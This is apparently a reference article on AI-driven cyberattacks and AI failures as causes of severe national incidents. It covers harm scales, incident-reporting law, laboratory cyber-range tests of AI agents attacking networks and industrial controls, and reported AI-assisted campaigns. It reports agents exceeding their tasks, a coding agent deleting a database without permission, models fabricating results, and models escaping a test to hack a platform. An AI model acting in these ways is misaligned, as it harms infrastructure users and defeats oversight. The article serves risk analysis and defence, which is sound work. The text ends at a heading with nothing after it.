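# AI-run cyberattacks and AI failures as causes of severe national incidents

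## Severe national incidents and the systems that run critical services

Critical services are those whose loss quickly endangers life or the economy: electricity, water, health care, transport, communications, payments and emergency response. Attackers can use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into the computers that run these services. Operators have also begun to depend on AI, so an AI failure can cause the service to fail. Much of the concern about both risks involves AI agents, which are AI models that plan and take actions with software tools over many steps.

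Suppose a criminal group seeking a ransom uses a team of AI agents to attack a water company that supplies a large city. The agents get into the office network, spend some days finding a way from there to the computers that run the treatment works, and then destroy the software that operators use to monitor and control the plant. Nobody can see tank levels or start a pump from the control room. Staff drive out and work the equipment by hand, which keeps some districts supplied. Other districts run dry, hospitals there cancel operations and rely on water from tankers, and the company needs months to rebuild its systems. Apart from the agents, this is close to a scenario that the UK government added to its public register of national risks in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

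In the other scenario, which involves no attacker, several dozen hospitals and ambulance dispatch centres have bought triage software from different vendors, but all of it runs on the same AI model. One night the model's provider has an outage, or releases an update that makes the model rate certain heart attacks as minor. If the model stops, staff notice within minutes but are slow to return to paper cards and their own judgement, because the centres cut their night shifts when they adopted the software. If the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, ambulances may go to the wrong calls for days before anyone notices a pattern. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once because they share a component.

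### How severe is severe?

The Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, a 2025 survey in which 64 experts judged five kinds of AI threat, sorted harm into five levels. An event's level depends on its death toll or its cost, whichever is more severe. Good Ancestors, the charity that ran the survey, published the scale in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government.

| Australian step | Deaths | Economic cost | UK label for the same deaths |
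|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | under A$20m | Minor |
| Moderate | 9–40 | A$20m–200m | Limited |
| Significant | 41–200 | A$200m–2bn | Moderate |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | A$2bn–20bn | Significant |
| Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over A$20bn | Catastrophic |

A severe national incident is an event at the "severe" step or above: more than 200 deaths, or more than A$2 billion in losses.

The Australian death bands are identical to those in the UK Government's 2023 National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The British money bands run from millions to tens of billions of pounds, and the Australian figures look like a conversion, since a pound bought roughly two Australian dollars in 2025. But the labels differ, which makes mistakes easy. A "moderate" event kills 41 to 200 people in the British register and 9 to 40 in the Australian key.

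Each step up the scale multiplies deaths by five and money by ten, so the ratio of money to deaths rises with severity. It is A$2.5 million per death at the top of "limited" (A$20 million and 8 deaths), A$10 million at the threshold of "severe" and A$20 million at the threshold of "catastrophic". The scale therefore does not set a fixed monetary value on a life, and an outage that kills nobody can still be severe if it stops enough business.

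UK officials score each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score seven kinds of impact, including public outrage, and combine the scores. They estimate the chance of accidents over five years and of malicious acts over two, so a cyberattack and an accidental failure with the same percentage have different chances of happening in any given year.

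On this method the water attack falls just short of severe. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it is rated "moderate", with up to 200 deaths, costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds and a likelihood of 5–25%. The government rates an accidental digital outage, modelled on the faulty security update that crashed computers worldwide in July 2024, anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. That is some reason to take an accidental outage at least as seriously as the attack, although neither rating is specific to AI. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) classes AI itself as a chronic risk, one that weakens security over years. It requires the departments responsible for sudden events to show how AI makes those events worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

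A "moderate" rating can also hide a much worse case. In the 2023 register, the UK Government grouped all cyberattacks on infrastructure together and plotted the average, which was moderate. It rated a failure of the national electricity grid, from any cause, as catastrophic, so an attack that brought down the grid would presumably be catastrophic too. By 2026 officials had also raised their rating for a general loss of drinking water to catastrophic, after further analysis showed larger effects on other essential services than they had expected.

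### Legal definitions of a serious incident

Legal definitions instead determine when a company must tell the authorities that something has gone wrong, and they set a much lower threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and one death is enough, so an incident can be serious in EU law and still rank at the lowest level of the Australian scale. On an ordinary reading, the infrastructure clause would not cover a blackout that ends after three days, because the disruption is reversible,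 but any deaths the blackout caused would still bring it within the definition.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report such an incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Most of this requirement has yet to take effect. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses in the AI Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water and power supply and AI that dispatches ambulances. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

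The California Legislature wrote numbers into its law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted in 2025, it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

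- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

If such a risk leads to harm, the developer must report it as a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

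California's "catastrophic" begins below Australia's "severe", because 51 deaths or US$1 billion (about A$1.5 billion at 2025 exchange rates) would be "significant" on the Australian scale. The expert study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much larger example of catastrophic harm, more than a million deaths or US$100 billion. An expert's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe therefore means little unless the reader knows what level of harm the expert had in mind.

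Each law also fits one of the two opening scenarios better than the other. The attack on the water company could fall under SB 53 if the agents ran on a frontier model, worked without meaningful supervision and did enough damage. The triage failure probably could not, however many people died, because a wrong priority code is not a cyberattack, a crime or an escape from control. European law was clearly written with failures like the triage one in mind. The attackers' agents would almost certainly not be a registered high-risk system, and in its draft guidance the European Commission (2025) leaves the most capable general-purpose models to a separate provision, Article 55. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, providers of those models have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

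A law that defines incidents mainly by the harm they cause can miss early warnings. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to evade monitoring. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). New York and Illinois have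 also passed incident-reporting laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares with California's.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition of an incident that does not depend on harm. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of the claims, including a near miss, would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. This definition would cover more events, but it would depend entirely on how well the developer wrote the argument. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released systems, so this definition too might miss an escape during a company's own testing.

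### From the office network to the valve

Utilities use information technology (IT) for office work such as email, payroll, customer accounts and maintenance records. Their operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Firewalls separate the two, and well-defended companies also have a buffer network that lets only a few kinds of data across, such as meter readings for billing. This separation is much stricter at some utilities than at others, and small utilities may have very little of it.

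On the OT side, operators in a control room use software that draws the plant on a screen, displays pressures and levels, raises alarms and sends commands to programmable controllers. These are small, rugged computers installed near the machinery. Each controller continuously reads its sensors, compares the reading with a target and adjusts a pump or valve. One that doses chlorine, for example, measures the chlorine in the outgoing water and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. It is dangerous for operators to lose their view of the plant, but the water does not stop at once, because controllers run locally and can often carry on for a while with their last targets.

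Many plants have a separate safety system that does not depend on the ordinary controls. It has its own sensors and shuts the process down when pressure, temperature or speed passes a fixed limit. Electricity grids have protective relays that disconnect a line before it burns out. Some protection involves no computer, such as a relief valve that the pressure pushes open. Staff can also go to the site and turn valves by hand, if the company has kept the handwheels and enough people who know the plant.

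Breaking into an office network is therefore very different from moving a valve. Offices run much the same software, so an attacker's experience carries over from one company to the next, but each plant is different. To do physical damage, an attacker has to cross from the office network into the control systems, learn how that plant works, get the controllers to accept harmful commands, and sustain the harm despite the safety systems and the people on site. A test in which an AI agent takes over an office network is good evidence about the early part of that sequence but rather weak evidence about the rest.

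A breach of office computers can also stop a critical service. In 2021 the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline after ransomware, malicious software that locks up data for a ransom, hit its office computers. The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry on electricity describes two routes, in which attackers either encrypt, steal or destroy data that critical systems depend on, or disrupt the operational systems themselves. Either can bring down transmission across Great Britain. The Record quotes the register on a comparable attack on gas supplies, in which people would die for lack of heating and medical treatment. Safety measures can also cut supply. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry on civil nuclear sites assumes an attack that could force a controlled shutdown as a precaution, temporarily cutting power to the grid.

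The triage software in the second scenario runs almost entirely on the IT side and has no physical safeguard such as a relief valve. It relies on nurses and dispatchers to notice when an answer looks wrong, and they need the time and authority to overrule it.

### Four possible causes

After an incident, investigators have to decide between four explanations, and the visible damage may be the same in all of them.

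A person may have directed AI agents to do harm. Good Ancestors, a charity, stresses the role of open-weight models in such cases. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so the developer can't withdraw the models or enforce their safeguards. The charity cites research in which such models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with about 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards.

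An agent may instead have exceeded its task, which Good Ancestors define as competent pursuit of an unintended goal. In their example, an agent asked for market research breaks into confidential databases to get it. An agent's attack on a system that nobody told it to attack is a self-started attack.

The agent may instead have pursued the goal its user intended but done it badly. Good Ancestors describe an agent that reports having tested a system's security but has invented the results, which leaves the system vulnerable. Unreliable AI is AI that makes mistakes, invents results or stops working.

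The remaining possibility is that people wrongly blame AI for an ordinary fault. The day after a cascading voltage surge blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025, Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage. As operators put AI into more control rooms, people will suspect AI in the same way, and ruling it out will require records of what the AI did and when. The European duty to report also depends on the likelihood of a causal link between the AI and the incident.

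Real cases don't always fit one category. Good Ancestors classifies a coding agent's deletion of a company's database in July 2025 as unreliability, but the agent acted without permission during a freeze on changes, which seems just as much like exceeding its authority. The opening scenarios can also overlap, since an attacker can overload or corrupt the AI a hospital depends on. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Extortion calls for better policing of criminals, whereas a triage model that misreads heart attacks needs to be made more accurate.

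### Degrees of autonomy in an attack

An "autonomous" cyberattack can involve varying amounts of human control. At the low end, a criminal does the work and asks a chatbot for help when stuck. At the next level, agents do most of the work while the criminal reads their reports and approves each important move. With less control still, the criminal names a victim and checks the results some days later. At the high end, the agents carry out an attack without anyone having named a victim.

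That list mixes two questions, who set the aim and who chose the steps. In an AI-run attack, AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps, whoever set the aim, so the purpose can be entirely that of a human criminal. In a self-started attack, the AI also sets the aim, which investigators can establish only from the agent's instructions and logs.

Percentages of autonomy can mislead. Suppose a log holds 5,000 actions by agents and four approvals by a person. By count, the attack is more than 99% autonomous, but the person may have approved the choice of victim, the move from the office network to the plant, the decision to cause damage and the ransom demand. The California Legislature used "meaningful" oversight as its test instead of a count, which is closer to what matters but harder to prove. Autonomy also affects the scale of harm fairly directly. A criminal who only names targets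 could attack many utilities at a time, rather than the few he could manage if he had to approve every move. There may also be no one who can stop unsupervised agents.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will perform as it should, while reliance is using the system. People may rely on a system without trusting it, or even without knowing they are using it. For example, someone who phones for an ambulance relies on the triage model in the dispatch centre but has probably never heard of it.

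Good Ancestors cites University of Melbourne research that found half of Australians use AI regularly, but only 36% are willing to trust it and 78% are concerned about negative outcomes. At least 14% of Australians therefore use AI regularly without being willing to trust it, so continued use after a disaster would be poor evidence that people still trusted it. For example, a hospital with a five-year contract and no spare staff will keep using its triage software even if its doctors don't trust it.

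Too much trust also does harm. Dispatchers who have seen the model get ten thousand calls right are less likely to question the next one, so its errors go uncorrected for longer. If an incident reveals that a system was never reliable, losing trust in it is justified. Loss of trust is a concern when it spreads to systems that work or follows from a fault that did not involve AI.

An incident need not be severe to erode public trust. An attack on a water utility's billing platform would not affect the water, but WaterISAC, through which US water utilities share threat information, warns in its *EPA Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) that such an attack can erode trust, as can one on treatment or monitoring systems.

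## Laboratory tests of AI attacks on networks and industrial equipment

Laboratory tests now cover much of the route an attacker would take from a utility's office network to its physical equipment. In results published in December 2026, two AI models took over a well-protected simulated office network in every run that finished. Two months earlier, a consultancy reported that AI agents had moved physical equipment in its industrial laboratory. None of these tests shows an agent keeping a service down while people try to restore it.

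### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attack or defence. Its virtual computers imitate an organisation's, with accounts, file servers and databases, and in most cases with weaknesses that the builders left in on purpose. The AI agent starts with a computer on or near this network, ordinary security tools and a goal. The model proposes a command, and a program around it, called a scaffold or harness, runs the command and returns the output. The model then reads the output and proposes the next command, and this repeats without human help until the agent reaches the goal or exhausts its budget. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, so it also limits the cost of a run.

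A run counts as a solve only if the agent reaches the final goal. If the test's builders know the route to that goal, they can also count the steps completed, which lets them compare models that all fail. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages: scanning the target, getting in, securing a lasting foothold, obtaining credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and reaching the objective. The objective is typically control of the system that manages the organisation's user accounts. An attacker who completed all seven stages at a water company would still be in the office network.

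Evaluators repeat each test because an agent takes a different path every time, but they rarely do more than a dozen runs. If an agent succeeds in three out of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. Even if it succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs, the lower bound is only 74%.

Solve rates can also jump when the underlying skill improves only modestly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its runs, and one that completes each step 99% of the time will finish about 72%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the effect is weaker in practice, but it is one reason models have gone so quickly from never finishing a range to finishing it often.

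### From "The Last Ones" to "Zero Energy"

The longest public series of range tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before and after release. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack. The institute's earlier *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours, so the human comparison is fairly rough.

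That paper tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The average number of steps completed with a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, which had a larger budget, completed 22 steps. That is more than two thirds of the steps in the attack, but they would take an expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the full attack, because the remaining steps take longer on average.

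In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance.

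"Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, gave better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved. Models released up to February 2026 had done badly on it. The most recent of them averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got beyond the third. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all seven steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

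The builders of both ranges planted a route through the network and let the agent start inside it. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed standard defensive practice and planted no route, so any way through was unintended.

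The agent began with access to the network but no login credentials. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division, and it received no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

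GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, drawing on the institute's technical report). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. News headlines mostly used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), but the median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that people spent those months building the network. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need.

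| Range | What it imitates | Planted route | Industrial control system | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended office network | Yes | No | 6 of 10 runs, Mythos Preview, May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial site | Yes | Yes, simulated | 3 of 10 runs, Mythos Preview, May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened office and research network | No | No | 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

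The Zero Energy range contains no operational technology (OT), although its name suggests a power company. Thesis9 describes it as an IT network, and Zorz lists its three parts as corporate, management and research. The result therefore provides a lot of evidence about the office side of a utility but no direct evidence about industrial equipment such as pumps.

AISI seems to have been most surprised that the two Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This behaviour is relevant to the "Critical" level, the highest in OpenAI's framework for classifying dangerous abilities. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise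 and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. AISI considers its results to support the rating, particularly on the second criterion.

A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, though a less dramatic one. The average success rate on a test of complete attack workflows rose from 27% to 59%. On tasks that involved finding new flaws in real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any task at the top level, "Elite", so GPT-6 Astra still often fails against real products. The jump from no solves to a perfect score on Zero Energy therefore probably overstates how much better GPT-6 Astra is in general.

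### Tests on industrial systems

Booz Allen ran the closest thing to a test on a working plant, in its isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, the agent moved from a compromise at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems and adapted when blocked. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) also reports that they manipulated physical equipment.

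Booz Allen's result is direct evidence about the step from the office network to the plant, which Zero Energy leaves out. The attack's speed also matters. A security team might well notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical Zero Energy run, but few utilities could investigate an alarm and cut off the control network within 16 minutes. However, the 16 minutes don't include the time needed to break in, because timing began once the agent was inside the network. How much the perfect score shows also depends on how demanding the objectives were. Moving a piece of equipment shows that a controller accepted a command, but whether that command would have spoiled a city's water or only set off an alarm and a shutdown depends on the plant.

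The security company Frenos tested whether ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. It gave them information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked for the steps needed to reach a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Another three, which Frenos also counted as frontier models, succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%.

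Carrying out an attack takes more than a plan. A real intruder would have to gather the information that Frenos gave the models, and could find out whether the plan was right about the plant only by trying it. The differences between the models' scores are also hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. A low score could mean that a model lacked the ability or that it declined to help, and an outsider cannot tell which. However, the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, said that a better harness could have raised the scores.

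Both firms sell security services, which gives them more reason to publish a frightening result than a dull one. *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the company had launched an AI product for detecting cyber threats in July. In its own report on AI attackers, Booz Allen urges the United States to speed up its work on both AI attack and AI defence. These interests are not grounds for dismissing the results, which fit AISI's findings on Cooling Tower, but outsiders would learn more if an independent body repeated the tests with named models and published the failures too.

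*Synthetic APTs* (2026), an academic study, gives some reason to think that infrastructure is a harder target than an ordinary office. It used two existing training exercises, one modelling a technology company and one modelling two critical infrastructure organisations. With no defender present, a single AI attacker could take over the company's network in one session. The infrastructure exercise took several sessions, and most of them ended in only partial compromise. The tests took place in mid-2026 or earlier, so the results may not hold for December's models.

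### More computing, longer tasks

An attacker can improve an agent's chances by paying to run it for longer, which takes no particular skill. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* found that each tenfold increase in tokens lets an agent complete roughly the same number of additional steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Getting a model further through an attack does not take much money. A 59% gain on Opus 4.6's average of 9.8 steps would bring it to 15.6, close to the 16 that Blockport reports for the same model. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. If the pattern continued, another six steps or so would require ten times as many tokens and cost about $850. The cost per extra step rises steeply, but $850 is trivial beside the ransoms that criminals demand from large companies. Newer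 models also get further for the same spending. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy used fewer tokens than AISI had allowed older models on The Last Ones, which is much easier.

AISI also measures progress with a "cyber time horizon". It gives models narrower tasks that each test a skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that it can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

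In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The difference compounds quickly:

- At eight months, horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year, which would turn 16 minutes into 45.
- At 4.7 months they grow 5.9-fold, which would turn 16 minutes into about 94.

Figures from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes the faster estimate more believable. AISI's figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

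The estimate is less reliable for the longest tasks. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under the tight limit of 2.5 million tokens that AISI sets to keep results comparable. Without that limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump. Since then, the Astra models have solved a range that AISI had expected to remain unsolved for some time. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes the period up to February 2026, and it more likely understates than overstates the pace since then.

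The doubling time is not enough to predict when an attack on a power grid might succeed, because the tasks are self-contained puzzles with no defender. AISI says the trend does not show how these abilities will carry over to defended, real-world systems.

### How far open-weight models lag

Makers of closed models can monitor users and ban accounts. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly the warning time defenders get before anyone can use a new ability without supervision.

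In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026 and matched the four-months-older Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. On the range The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse on the range than an older and weaker closed model. Open-weight models seem to be further behind at long attacks than at single skills, though AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

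Open-weight models are also cheap. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 for the two Opus models. An attacker with a thousand possible victims might reasonably prefer a cheaper model even if it is weaker. According to the NCSC, some attackers already use cheap open models against real organisations, though only to exploit familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

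If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, between March and June 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection because it measured the lag using closed models released before the big jumps of April 2026, and it did not know whether open-weight developers could reproduce those jumps as quickly.

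### What the tests leave out

How much of the laboratory evidence applies to an attack on a real water company depends on what the tests left out or simplified.

AISI switched off OpenAI's deployment safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. With safeguards on, OpenAI's own tests tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also monitors accounts and refuses more requests from users it considers risky. Safeguards like these probably stop most casual attackers. They would do nothing against someone who had stolen the model or a government that had built its own, and they will matter less once open-weight models catch up.

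The starting position helped the agents too. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin after the attacker has got in. Zero Energy was meant to begin outside, but a configuration mistake gave the models too much access to internal systems, so AISI treats the result as assuming an existing foothold. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. This caveat offers utilities little reassurance, because footholds are often easy to get. One employee who opens a malicious attachment can provide one. The range had no internet access and no employees whom the agents could deceive to get in.

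Other simplifications also made the test easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search through. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work properly in the simulation. The machines also lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards, though many real utilities are probably further behind.

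The lack of defenders is a more serious gap. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI watched the alerts or tried to remove the intruder. The test therefore cannot show whether the models could have stayed hidden, kept their access or caused damage on a live network.

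Defenders matter partly because they limit the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If, as a hypothetical, each failed attempt had a 50% chance of alerting a team that shut the attacker out for good, the agent's chance of ever succeeding would fall to 46%, even with no other limit on attempts. The number of attempts matters less for a model that succeeds nearly every time, but a single 15-hour run contains many actions, any of which might trigger an alert.

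*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, included defensive software on the target machines. The AI agents sometimes got past it, but they left warning signals, and their results varied considerably between runs. These tests date from June, before the Astra models. By October, Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin was telling reporters that agents can already scout a network without necessarily setting off alerts.

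The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its red teams, human specialists who attack an organisation to test it, against two critical infrastructure organisations. They reached the systems that control accounts at both. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other noticed nothing. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often intrusions go undetected, but for a utility like the second one, a test range without defenders may be a reasonable model. The NCSC evidently does not expect defenders to cope unaided. Its response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

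The difficulty of learning specialised OT has often deterred hackers, but security experts quoted in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) believe that AI is lowering this barrier. The Booz Allen test supports their view, since the models coped with systems they had not seen before. Zero Energy provides no evidence on this point because it has no OT. Most plants are also less orderly than a laboratory, and may contain decades of equipment from different makers and undocumented changes. That disorder would slow an agent, but it also slows the staff who make repairs.

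The biggest gap in these tests is the last part of an attack, when the intruder has to sustain harm despite independent safety systems and people who can run the plant by hand. Completing seven steps on Cooling Tower or moving equipment in a laboratory doesn't show that an AI could defeat a pressure relief valve or keep a city's water off for a week. A better test would put AI attackers against live defenders on real industrial equipment and measure how long the service stayed down. Locked Shields is a similar exercise for human defenders from NATO countries and their allies. According to Computer Weekly, this year it has 16 teams protecting real industrial control systems and physical equipment under live attack, with consequences for a national-scale power grid.

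However, an agent can disrupt a plant without fully controlling it. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service, as Sabin notes. An attack confined to the office network can also interrupt service, as ransomware did at Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The Zero Energy result is directly relevant to that kind of disruption, even though the range contains no pumps or valves.

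## Reported attacks in which people used AI agents

Since September 2025, AI companies, security firms and governments have reported attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. People set the goals in all the well-documented cases, and the main harm was stolen data. In the summer of 2026, hackers disrupted small water systems in the United States and reportedly forced a British power plant to shut for four days, but there is little evidence that AI agents took part in those attacks.

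### Espionage and mass break-ins, 2025 to early 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped an espionage campaign in which its model Claude, acting as an agent, carried out most of the operation. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Blaze, which quotes Anthropic's report. The attackers breached only a few of the targets.

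People chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Because those people made decisions such as when to move from scouting to breaking in and which data to take, the percentage understates their role. Claude also invented results and sometimes presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check what it reported.

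Anthropic could describe the agent's behaviour in this detail because the attackers were using its service. Outsiders cannot fully check the account, but few later cases have such direct evidence.

The next large campaign took less skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, one attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's security researchers reported the campaign, and Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* summarises their findings. The attacker used AI to plan, write tools and make decisions during the campaign, and seems to have picked victims more or less at random. The attacker got in through weak or reused passwords where there was no second login check, and struggled where owners had installed updates and enforced access controls. After breaking in, the attacker targeted stored passwords and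 backup systems, which suggests preparation for ransomware.

### Taiwan, July 2026

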